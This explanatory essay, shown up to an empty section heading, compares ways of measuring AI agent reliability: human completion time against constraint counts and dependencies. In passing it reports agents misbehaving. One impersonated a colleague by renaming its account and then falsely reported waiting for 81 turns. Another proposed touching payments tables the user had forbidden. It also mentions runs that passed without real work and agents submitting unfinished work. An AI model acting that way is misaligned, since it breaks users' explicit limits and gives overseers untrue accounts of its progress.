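# Measuring agent reliability by the number of interacting constraints rather than task duration

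## Task difficulty, constraints and dependencies

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Researchers usually rank agents by how long their tasks would take a skilled person, so an agent that can finish a day's work counts as more capable than one that can finish an hour's. A rival idea is that agents fail because of how many conditions they must satisfy together and how those conditions depend on one another, regardless of how long the work would take a person.

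Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, contrast two coding tasks. In one, an agent makes a hundred renames in a program, none of which affects any other. In the other, it changes a database's schema (the plan of its tables and columns), then carries the change through the storage code that reads and writes those tables, the API through which other programs request the data, and the client app that people use. The schema change has only four stages, far fewer than the renames, but a mistake in the schema causes errors in the storage code that spread all the way to the client.

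Whether an agent is more likely to fail at a hundred renames or a four-stage schema change depends partly on how it makes the renames. Assuming errors are independent, an agent that makes the renames one at a time and gets each right 99% of the time will get all hundred right in about 37% of attempts. Under the same assumption, an agent that gets each stage of the schema change right 90% of the time will complete that job in about 66% of attempts. But an agent can also make all the renames with a single script, and then it only has to get the script right.

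The amount of work does seem to cause some trouble by itself. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 1,050 business tasks with workloads of 64,000 to a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Across that range, the average share of intermediate goals completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. On the big tasks, agents more often submitted unfinished work while they still had tool calls left. But later activities in the tasks also depended on earlier outputs, so the amount of work alone may not explain the drop.

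If a programmer needs three hours for either job, human time gives no reason to expect different results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a time horizon for each agent, which is the human time at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Yet METR wouldn't treat the two jobs alike. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it explains that a thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up and work in parallel. By that reasoning, the renames are a two-minute task done a hundred times. The rule is sensible, but it depends on how the parts of a job connect, which total human time doesn't measure.

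### Terms

Reliability here means the probability that an agent completes a given task, which testers estimate by running the task repeatedly. An agent that books the right restaurant table in eight runs out of ten has an estimated reliability of 80% on that booking. (It counts as an agent because it searches for tables, checks the times and fills in the form; a chatbot that merely recommends a restaurant doesn't.)

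A constraint is a condition that the finished result must meet, such as a dinner that costs under $200. A dependency exists when one part of the work needs the result of another, as icing a cake requires baking it first. Constraints interact when satisfying one changes what will satisfy another. For example, a host with $200 to spend who buys expensive fish has to look for cheaper wine.

A constraint graph shows each choice in a task as a point and joins two points with a line when a constraint links them. In a seating plan, each guest's seat is a choice, so each guest is a point, and a line joins any two guests who mustn't sit side by side. Two plans with the same number of lines can have very different shapes, which is the first reason to look at how constraints are linked as well as how many there are.

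Dependency is easy to confuse with interaction, but it can run in only one direction. Baking affects icing but icing doesn't affect baking, whereas the fish and the wine affect each other. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) makes a similar distinction for work inside organizations. In pooled work, each activity adds its own piece. In sequential work, one activity's output feeds the next. In reciprocal work, each activity's output feeds the other and both have to adjust. These definitions cover only work shared between different people or departments, not the steps of one agent's own job, so applying them to the two coding jobs is an analogy, though a useful one. The renames are pooled. The schema change is sequential, but it becomes reciprocal if the storage code proves too slow and the programmer has to go back and alter the schema.

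Agents can meet every individual requirement and still violate a dependency between them. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, agents often performed the required actions in the wrong order.

### Six kinds of length

"A long task" can mean at least six things. The figures below are invented, but they show how differently the two jobs can score.

| Quantity | What it counts | Renames | Schema change |
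|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | How long a skilled person takes to complete the task | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Steps taken | Actions the agent actually makes | 3 | 40 |
| Work exposure | Separately checkable stages the task requires | 100 | 4 |
| Dependency depth | Stages on the longest chain in which each needs the one before | 1 | 4 |
| Constraint count (k) | Constraints that must all hold | 101 | 9 |
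| Visible history | Text the model can see when it picks its next action | 1 page | 60 pages |

A task can take a person longer without requiring more thought. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) contrasts thirty minutes of working through a problem with thirty minutes of waiting for a program to compile. Tasks that are quick for people can also be hard for agents. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary computer work, 44.4% of the tasks with an estimated human time under half an hour were hard for the agents tested, compared with 76.3% of those over two hours. People also differ in how long they take. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change their growth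 rate.

**Steps taken** depend on the agent as much as on the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The run took 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent, so its step count is a poor measure of the task's length. More commonly, repeated failures can stretch a job of 20 operations to 80.

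One remedy is to count the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, as Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) do in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. In their example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. This method requires someone to know the shortest route, which is easier for shopping than for debugging. The number of input files can't replace this count, because in *WorkBorne* (2026) it had almost no association with how many turns agents took (0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1). The way inputs and outputs were related mattered more.

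Peng and colleagues propose two measures to tell the two coding jobs apart, **work exposure** and **dependency depth**. Going from ten renames to a hundred multiplies work exposure by ten but leaves dependency depth at one. Four unrelated bug fixes have the same work exposure as the schema change, four, but a dependency depth of one instead of four. There is a precedent in the study of human work, where Wood (1986) divided complexity into the number of steps, the ties between them, and the uncertainty of the surroundings. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) adopt this division in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, but measure only the number of steps because task descriptions rarely reveal the other two.

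Both measures depend on how someone divides the task into stages and, as Peng and colleagues stress, are not properties of the task itself. If a tester checks all hundred renames with one test, they count as a single stage. The structure can also change during the work. If an agent makes the renames one at a time in one long conversation, it reads each rename before making the next, so an early mistake can cause errors in later, unrelated renames.

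*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a second meaning of depth, the number of turns that an agent must take in sequence because it needs the output of its last commands to choose the next ones. An agent that knew the whole codebase could write the schema change as one script, in the right order, and finish in one turn, although the dependency depth would still be four. An unfamiliar error message halfway through would require another turn, because the agent would have to read it before choosing its next command.

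To measure this, Huang and colleagues told agents how many turns they had, stopped them at that limit, and recorded the lowest limit at which either of two models passed. For 88 tasks from one dataset, the median was one turn, although a Gemini model working without that limit had taken a median of eight. On two sets of tasks that people had written or reviewed, they also compared depth with the amount of work, measured by the length of the reference solution. Tasks large in both were clearly harder for other models than tasks small in both, but tasks large in only one were not. That suggests neither the renames nor a short, predictable migration is the hardest kind of task, though the comparison covers only 105 tasks, all of which at least one model had solved, and counts any task needing two or more turns as deep.

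**Constraint count** can rise without adding stages. If the schema change must also keep old clients working and cause no downtime, k rises by two, but the stages are still schema, storage, API and client. Human time may rise a lot or hardly at all. It can even fall, since a constraint like "use the library we already have" saves a programmer from choosing one.

**Visible history** can vary while the task stays the same. Peng and colleagues suggest giving an agent the same series of simple operations three ways: with the full history in view, with a summary in its place, and with a fresh start. If the testers held everything else fixed, any difference in reliability would come from the history. When the history is long, an agent can overlook an instruction that is still visible. Wang, Bai and colleagues list a failure in which a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database,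 and much later, during a cleanup, the agent proposes deleting an index from the payments tables.

These quantities tend to grow together unless tasks are designed to separate them. In *Anchor* (2026), which is unrelated to the coding benchmark ANCHOR, success on 300 business-planning tasks fell as the number of constraints rose, but it also fell as the numbers of manufacturing orders, purchase orders and vendors rose. A bigger factory has more of all four, so plotting success against any one of them can't show which causes the decline.

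### What depends on the choice

Which tasks to delegate depends on the measure used. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues propose grouping tasks by their number of steps, finding the largest number at which the agent still succeeds often enough (80% of the time, say), and splitting anything bigger. Someone who applied this rule to stages would delegate the four-stage schema change whole and split the renames. Using dependency depth would lead to the opposite choice, and human time wouldn't separate the two tasks, since each takes a person three hours. Splitting also works much better for the renames, because if the schema change is divided among four runs, somebody still has to make sure that the API fits the storage code.

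Forecasts have the same problem. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best agents would succeed about half the time on 24-hour software tasks. By March, METR's estimate for a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. Even a correct forecast would not show which 24-hour tasks an agent can do. METR (2026) noted in January that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. If agents fail because of dependencies, a horizon of several months on self-contained tasks may not carry over to a project of the same length involving a dozen people.

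Test designers have to estimate a task's difficulty before any agent attempts it, because running agents is expensive. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) calculate that ten attempts at each of 100 tasks could consume 100 million tokens, and they test how well difficulty can be predicted beforehand. Across 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, description length was nearly useless as a predictor, with a rank correlation of about 0.1 with difficulty. Their best combination of features reached 0.40, but only 0.23 on held-out benchmarks.

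Some designers assume what makes a task difficult. *EVIDENT* (2026), a test for agents that operate screens, adds one point of difficulty when a task has four or more conditions to satisfy and another when its instructions exceed 170 characters. Other designers have built tasks that were meant to be long but turned out short. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, 94% of the 296 machine-generated tasks that a model solved needed no more than three turns. Peng and colleagues propose building shallow and deep versions of the same kind of job, with stages that are equally hard for agents when attempted separately, so that a gap in performance between the versions reflects the dependencies.

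Three positions compete to explain what makes a task hard for an agent:

- **Human time:** the longer a skilled person needs for a task, the less likely an agent is to complete it.
- **Constraint count:** an agent's chance of success falls with the number of constraints that must all hold, because each is another opportunity to fail.
- **Linkage:** the way constraints and dependencies connect decides how hard a task is, so two tasks with the same human time and the same number of constraints can differ greatly in difficulty.

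## The case for human completion time

Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) cover a narrow range of difficulty. Early models fail nearly every task. Once later models pass nearly every task, researchers write a harder set, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses the time people take to complete tasks to place both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could only continue a piece of text, and the agents of 2025 on a single scale.

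### How METR calculates a time horizon

The paper's 170 tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules shown only through examples, takes 56 minutes. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trades run 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions.

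METR hired professionals averaging about five years' experience, generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asked them to finish as fast as they could. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest and would dominate an ordinary average.

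Failed attempts don't count toward a task's completion time, although 272 of the 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute failed. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, defended this in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* on AXRP, arguing that a failure may only mean that the person had never used a particular tool, got bored, or gave up early in the hope of an easier task and its bonus. Still, leaving out failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, agents' horizons rose by 28–47%.

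Each agent then attempts every task several times (eight in the 2025 paper, six in METR's later tests), and each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. On seven research tasks rated at eight hours, for example, an agent has to match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check for runs that passed without the agent really doing the task. To stop groups of similar tasks from dominating, Kwa and colleagues divide each task's weight by the square root of the size of its group, so a group of nine counts three times as much as a single task instead of nine.

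Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two lowers an agent's odds by the same factor as going from four hours to eight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this assumption fails for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, where extra human time adds almost no difficulty.

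GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, makes a good worked example. It had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The formula is easier to use as odds, which equal (h/t)^β. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. At 25 minutes, h/t is 137/25, or 5.48, and raising 5.48 to the power of 0.81 gives about 4, so β is about 0.81. For a one-hour task, h/t is 2.28, the odds are about 1.95 to 1, and the predicted chance of success is 66%. The same sum gives the rest of the curve:

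| Human time | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

These percentages are averages over many tasks, and GPT-5 doesn't have an even chance on each two-hour task. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an agent can consistently pass one task and fail another that takes people about as long. Something besides human time must explain the difference, and constraints and dependencies are among the possible explanations.

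The 80% horizon is also less trustworthy than the 50% horizon. Two parameters, h and β, determine the whole curve, so better results on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon. If GPT-5's 50% horizon rose to three hours while β fell to 0.6, its 80% horizon would drop from 25 minutes to 18, even if it did no worse on short tasks.

This method can't yet measure time horizons at higher reliability. Extending GPT-5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR doesn't report such figures. In a note on METR's site, one of the paper's main authors estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of human time, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. This limit matters for delegation because the same author thinks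 some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

### Why METR chose time

Human completion time is measured in units everyone already knows. A score of 62% on a benchmark means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions, but most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in an afternoon. Cotra, who now works at METR, considers human completion time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

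Instead of timing people, METR could have asked them to rate each task's difficulty, counted the years of education it requires, or used the share of people who succeed. Rein told AXRP that he would expect difficulty ratings and success rates to track expertise, which other benchmarks already cover. By then models could solve International Math Olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet they often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wanted a scale that would show this weakness. If everyone it times already has the relevant expertise, the time they take should depend more on how much there is to do. Rein's intuition was that completion time approximates "the number of actions that are required to complete this task", though he thought actions would be harder to estimate than hours.

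He didn't mean the actions an agent takes, which can be surprisingly few. He said agents took roughly 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning before each one.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, worried that timing only the people who succeed makes tasks of very different difficulty look alike. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation can do it in a couple of minutes, about as long as it takes to multiply 67 by 34 by hand. Rein thought this identified what was distinctive about the method, since METR wanted to factor expertise out. But the method can't remove the effect of expertise completely. One of METR's long tasks is to find two inputs that give the same output in a weakened version of an old hashing algorithm (a formula that turns data into a short code). Rein said this task depended more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

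Rein acknowledged that METR hasn't tested human time against every alternative. Filan suggested one from reinforcement learning. It starts with a player that acts at random and finds the best action, assuming the player will keep acting at random afterwards. It then finds the best action given that improved play, and so on. The number of rounds needed to play well is a measure of difficulty that captures, in Filan's words, "how much do things depend on things". This method requires a precise score to maximize, but it comes much closer than human time to measuring dependencies directly.

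### A steady trend from imprecise measurements

The best evidence for human time is how regular the results look. Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate across all models was lower on tasks that took humans longer, and that a linear fit to the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, a factor of 3,300. It doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

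Individual horizons are much less certain than the growth rate. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The growth rate is more certain because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If a suite contains unusually hard two-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too short, but the growth rate hardly changes. For the same reason, according to the note on METR's site, it makes little difference whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds.

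The growth rate varies with the kind of task. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real fixes to open-source software, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time estimates for the easier fixes were too low. Horizons vary far more than growth rates do. METR found that horizons for math were similar to those for software, but horizons for computer work that relies on seeing the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Poor perception is one of the causes. An agent that can't find a button on the screen may fail a two-minute task with hardly any constraints.

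A steady trend also can't show that duration itself makes tasks hard, because longer tasks usually have more constraints and dependencies. If agents got better at handling those, their time horizons would grow just as smoothly.

### What METR counts as one task

METR's definition of a task already partly accounts for dependencies. METR wants each task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. This rules out a set of a thousand math problems or a search for scattered facts in ten million words of text, which a team could quickly divide up. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

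Human completion time can also reflect constraints that nobody has counted. If a programmer's fix for one bug breaks another feature, the time spent repairing that feature adds to the total. Measuring time can therefore capture some of the extra work that interacting constraints cause, and unlike counting constraints, it doesn't require deciding where one ends and the next begins.

But METR's definition only determines which jobs count as tasks, not how much the steps in each one depend on each other. Suppose a job has three independent two-hour parts, followed by an hour of fitting them together. The last hour stops it from splitting completely, so it can count as one task. A person working alone would need seven hours, but three people could finish it in three. Another job might consist of seven one-hour stages, each of which needs the one before, so extra people wouldn't speed it up. Both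 are seven-hour tasks. The note on METR's site describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, but a single worker does everything in series, including work that could have been done in parallel.

A stricter rule could use the shortest time in which a team of any size could finish. That would separate the two jobs, at three hours and seven hours, but someone would first have to map the dependencies in every task, and timing a person avoids that work.

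### Messiness and unfamiliar code

Kwa and colleagues found signs in their own data that human completion time doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for agents. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task is novel, whether resources are limited, and whether the environment changes during the work. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

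The team also read 63 failed runs. In 12 of its 31 runs, an early GPT-4 model repeated an action that had already failed, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4, though its failures were on harder tasks. Agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

A task's messiness is separate from its number of constraints. A tax form can have fifty exact requirements and still be tidy, while a request to "make the website more appealing" is messy even though it has almost none. A changing environment is closer to interaction, because choices that worked earlier may stop working. Messiness ratings are also subjective. Rein told AXRP that one colleague would call hardly any of METR's tasks messy, since they all have automatic scoring rules and instructions that explain what to do. Deciding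 what to do is often the hard part of ordinary work.

METR also found that completion time depends heavily on who does the task. In a small experiment on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to make the same fixes. Agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. A fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes could therefore count as 50 minutes to three hours on METR's scale. The finished fix has to meet the same constraints whoever writes it, so the extra time presumably goes into learning how the code works and what a change might break. METR therefore advises treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

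Human completion time might predict agent reliability better than a count of constraints, in part because it also reflects how hard the constraints are to find. Two software fixes could have the same constraints, but with all of them written down for the first fix and half of them buried in unfamiliar code for the second. A contractor would need longer for the second, and an agent might well find it harder too.

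### The 2026 updates

During 2026, METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best agents reliably. In January METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite and got results mostly within the earlier confidence intervals. But according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best agents passed almost every task in even the larger suite. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

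*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) presents METR's results from a new task suite, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier pace of doubling every seven months.

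The longer tasks weaken the first step of the method, however. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, whereas researchers estimated only 21 for the 2025 paper. Paying skilled people to spend weeks on a task is expensive, a problem Rein had foreseen. Random errors in the estimates would largely cancel out. But if METR consistently overestimated the times for the longest tasks, it would overstate the growth of the best agents' horizons. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, had already raised the possibility of such a bias in the 2025 results, according to a note on METR's site.

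Agents did worse on the open-ended tasks, which require judgment. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, and the METR staff who scored the designs found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. In another task, agents were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

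It's unclear whether these failures favor measuring by time or by constraints. Agents may fail because a good test has to measure the right ability, resist cheating, and be neither too easy nor too hard, and changing it to meet one condition can easily spoil another. They may also fail because nobody tells them these conditions and they don't know what a good test looks like. METR has too few judgment tasks to separate the two explanations, or even to tell how fast agents are improving at this kind of work.

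The gap also appears outside METR's tests. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Faisal also describes a calculation by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the 80% horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Real work at a company differs from METR's tasks in messiness, in how much background it assumes and in who judges the result, so the calculation can't show which of these differences causes the gap.

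## The case for counting constraints

The simplest alternative to measuring tasks by human time is to count their constraints, since an agent that misses even one fails the task. If a host needs a restaurant that is open on Fridays, seats six, serves vegan food and has no stairs, an agent that picks one meeting only three of these requirements has still failed.

### The arithmetic of joint success

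Suppose an agent satisfies each constraint with the same probability p, and satisfying one makes it neither more nor less likely to satisfy another. It then satisfies two constraints with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and all k of them with

joint success rate = p^k

At 95% per constraint, the restaurant booking succeeds 81% of the time. To find the number of constraints at which the agent succeeds half the time, set p^k equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

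k = ln 0.5 / ln p

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the number of constraints at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. For any p, the 80% point is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.322, times the 50% point.

| Success per constraint (p) | 80% point | 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 constraints | 7 constraints |
| 95% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |

Raising an agent's reliability on each constraint from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a single-step test, but it multiplies the number of constraints the agent can manage by ten. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to steps to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. The steady doubling of METR's time horizons could come from smaller and smaller gains in per-step accuracy.

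Real constraints and stages differ in difficulty, so the more general version, called the product baseline, multiplies their separate success rates. An agent that passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 80% of the time should pass both 72% of the time. In an example from Peng and colleagues, an agent that has an 80% success rate on each of four independent repairs should complete all four in 41% of attempts. The number of repairs is enough to explain a result of 41%, but not a result of 10%. They treat the formula as a null model to compare with real runs, and they advise multiplying the rates within each task before averaging across tasks.

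### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need, which survival analysts call a constant hazard rate. Success then halves with every fixed amount of human time, just as a radioactive sample does, and the 50% time horizon h is the agent's half-life:

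success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

Ord argued that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, because a long task is a series of subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord judged that this curve fit METR's results about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two, though he hadn't compared them formally. Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon is 0.322 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered within the margin of error. But GPT-5's ratio is 0.18, and the 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while the model predicts about three times. All of these measured ratios are lower than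 predicted, which means agents fail on fairly short tasks more often than a half-life implies.

### Converting hours into constraints

Human time may predict failure only because longer tasks contain more things to get right. In that case a time horizon is a constraint count in other units. If each hour of human work brings c constraints, a task of t hours has c × t of them, and the agent succeeds with probability p^(c × t). Its time horizon is

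h = ln 0.5 / (c × ln p)

With 30 constraints an hour and a 99% success rate on each, the horizon is 69/30 hours, or about 2 hours 18 minutes, almost the same as GPT-5's. But 15 constraints an hour at 98% gives nearly the same horizon, so we can't infer from the horizon alone how many constraints the tasks contain or how often the agent satisfies each one.

Results can favor one measure over the other only if c, the number of constraints per hour, varies between tasks, because otherwise hours and constraints rank tasks in the same order. For example, two tasks might each take a person two hours, but one has 10 constraints an hour and the other has 60. If the chance of success is p^k, where p is the chance of satisfying each constraint and k is the number of constraints, an agent with a p of 99% has an 82% chance on the first task and a 30% chance on the second. A prediction based on human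 time would be the same for both. Real tasks do differ in this way, since waiting for a program to compile adds time without adding constraints, while filling in a tax form involves many constraints an hour. The case for counting constraints therefore depends on whether agents do worse on the dense tasks, and on whether p^k reasonably describes how they fail.

### Constraints of unequal difficulty

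A count is useful only if the things counted are comparable. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked for running totals. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 additions in one go with at least 80% accuracy, which by the formula means about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, its success would fall to 50% after nearly 7,000 steps. Yet GPT-5 fails about half of METR's tasks that take people a little over two hours, and those tasks are unlikely to contain 7,000 separate requirements. Most of their requirements must be much harder than looking up a number and adding it.

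A single hard constraint can matter more than all the others in a task. If an agent satisfies nine constraints 99% of the time and a tenth 50% of the time, it completes the task in 46% of attempts. Removing five of the easy constraints raises the completion rate only to 48%. Using the average success rate for all ten would predict 54%, because the product of unequal rates is always lower than the product of equal rates with the same average.

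*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* takes this to the extreme, with a model in which only the hardest subtask counts. Agents fail longer tasks more often because those tasks are more likely to include a very hard subtask. The model draws n random numbers for a task n units long and m for an agent of ability m. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is m/(m + n).

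This is METR's logistic curve with the slope β fixed at 1. In the post, fits to METR's data gave β values between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models, usually a little below 1, as noisy estimates of task length would produce. Fixing β at 1 also puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is closer to most measurements than the one third predicted by Ord's half-life model. For a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the curve predicts 9% success, compared with 0.1% under a half-life. Ord replied that he considered his own model a null hypothesis and expected something to beat it eventually. Longer tasks probably have both more subtasks and harder ones. If so, a plain count of constraints would overestimate how much adding easy constraints lowers the success rate and underestimate how much adding a hard one does.

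Differences in difficulty between tasks also distort the curve. Suppose an agent satisfies 99% of constraints in half of its tasks and 91% in the other half, an average of 95%. With 14 constraints per task, it succeeds 57% of the time, close to the 49% that the average implies. With 70 constraints, it succeeds 25% of the time instead of 3%, because nearly all the successes now come from the easier tasks. Anyone who saw only the combined curve might conclude that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

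In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded that the hazard falls during a task and withdrew the assumption that it is constant. He relied on fits of a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that equals 1 when the hazard is constant and is lower when the hazard falls. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such curves can also come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, as long as the hazard differs from task to task. Ord had raised this possibility himself in a 2025 footnote.

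Repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task, even if some tasks are harder than others at every length. For the median strong model in METR's data, Zhao's estimates imply that two attempts both succeeded about as often as one attempt at tasks only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. The hazard may rise during a task, or an agent may either have what a task requires or lack it, so that its attempts mostly succeed or fail together. Zhao concludes that separating these explanations requires testing the same task at several lengths. In the newer of METR's two data releases, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten strong models once Zhao kept only tasks that people had timed.

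An agent that satisfies 99% of constraints (p = 0.99) may fail at random on one constraint in a hundred, or there may be a fixed 1% of constraints that it can never satisfy. In both cases, its average success rate over many tasks with k constraints is p^k. If the failures are random, an agent facing 69 constraints has an even chance on every attempt, so a second try is worthwhile. If they are fixed, it passes about half of such tasks every time and fails the rest every time, so p^k predicts its average success across tasks correctly but its reliability on any particular task badly.

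### When one failure affects another

Failures of different constraints may also be linked. Suppose an agent satisfies each of ten constraints 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, it satisfies all ten in 35% of attempts. If one misreading of the instructions causes all ten failures together, the joint success rate is 90%. If no two failures ever happen in the same attempt, every attempt contains exactly one and the rate is zero. So with only a 90% pass rate per constraint to go on, joint success could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. When the agent satisfies each constraint 99% of the time, the range is only 90% to 99%, and the assumption of independence hardly matters.

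An early error can also cause later ones. In the running-total test, when Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy, their chance of a perfect record would have taken 69 turns to fall to half. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, dropped below half within 15 turns. The researchers then changed the share of errors in the models' earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were just as susceptible. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering showed no such effect, so this dependence between errors may matter less for current agents than for older ones.

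A good fit to p^k doesn't prove that p is constant. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. A curve of the form p^k fit better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Some of that fall may have come from early mistakes that made every later answer wrong. In a task where agents followed a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. With a constant p, doubling the length would have squared that rate to 76%, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time.

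### Agents that repair their errors

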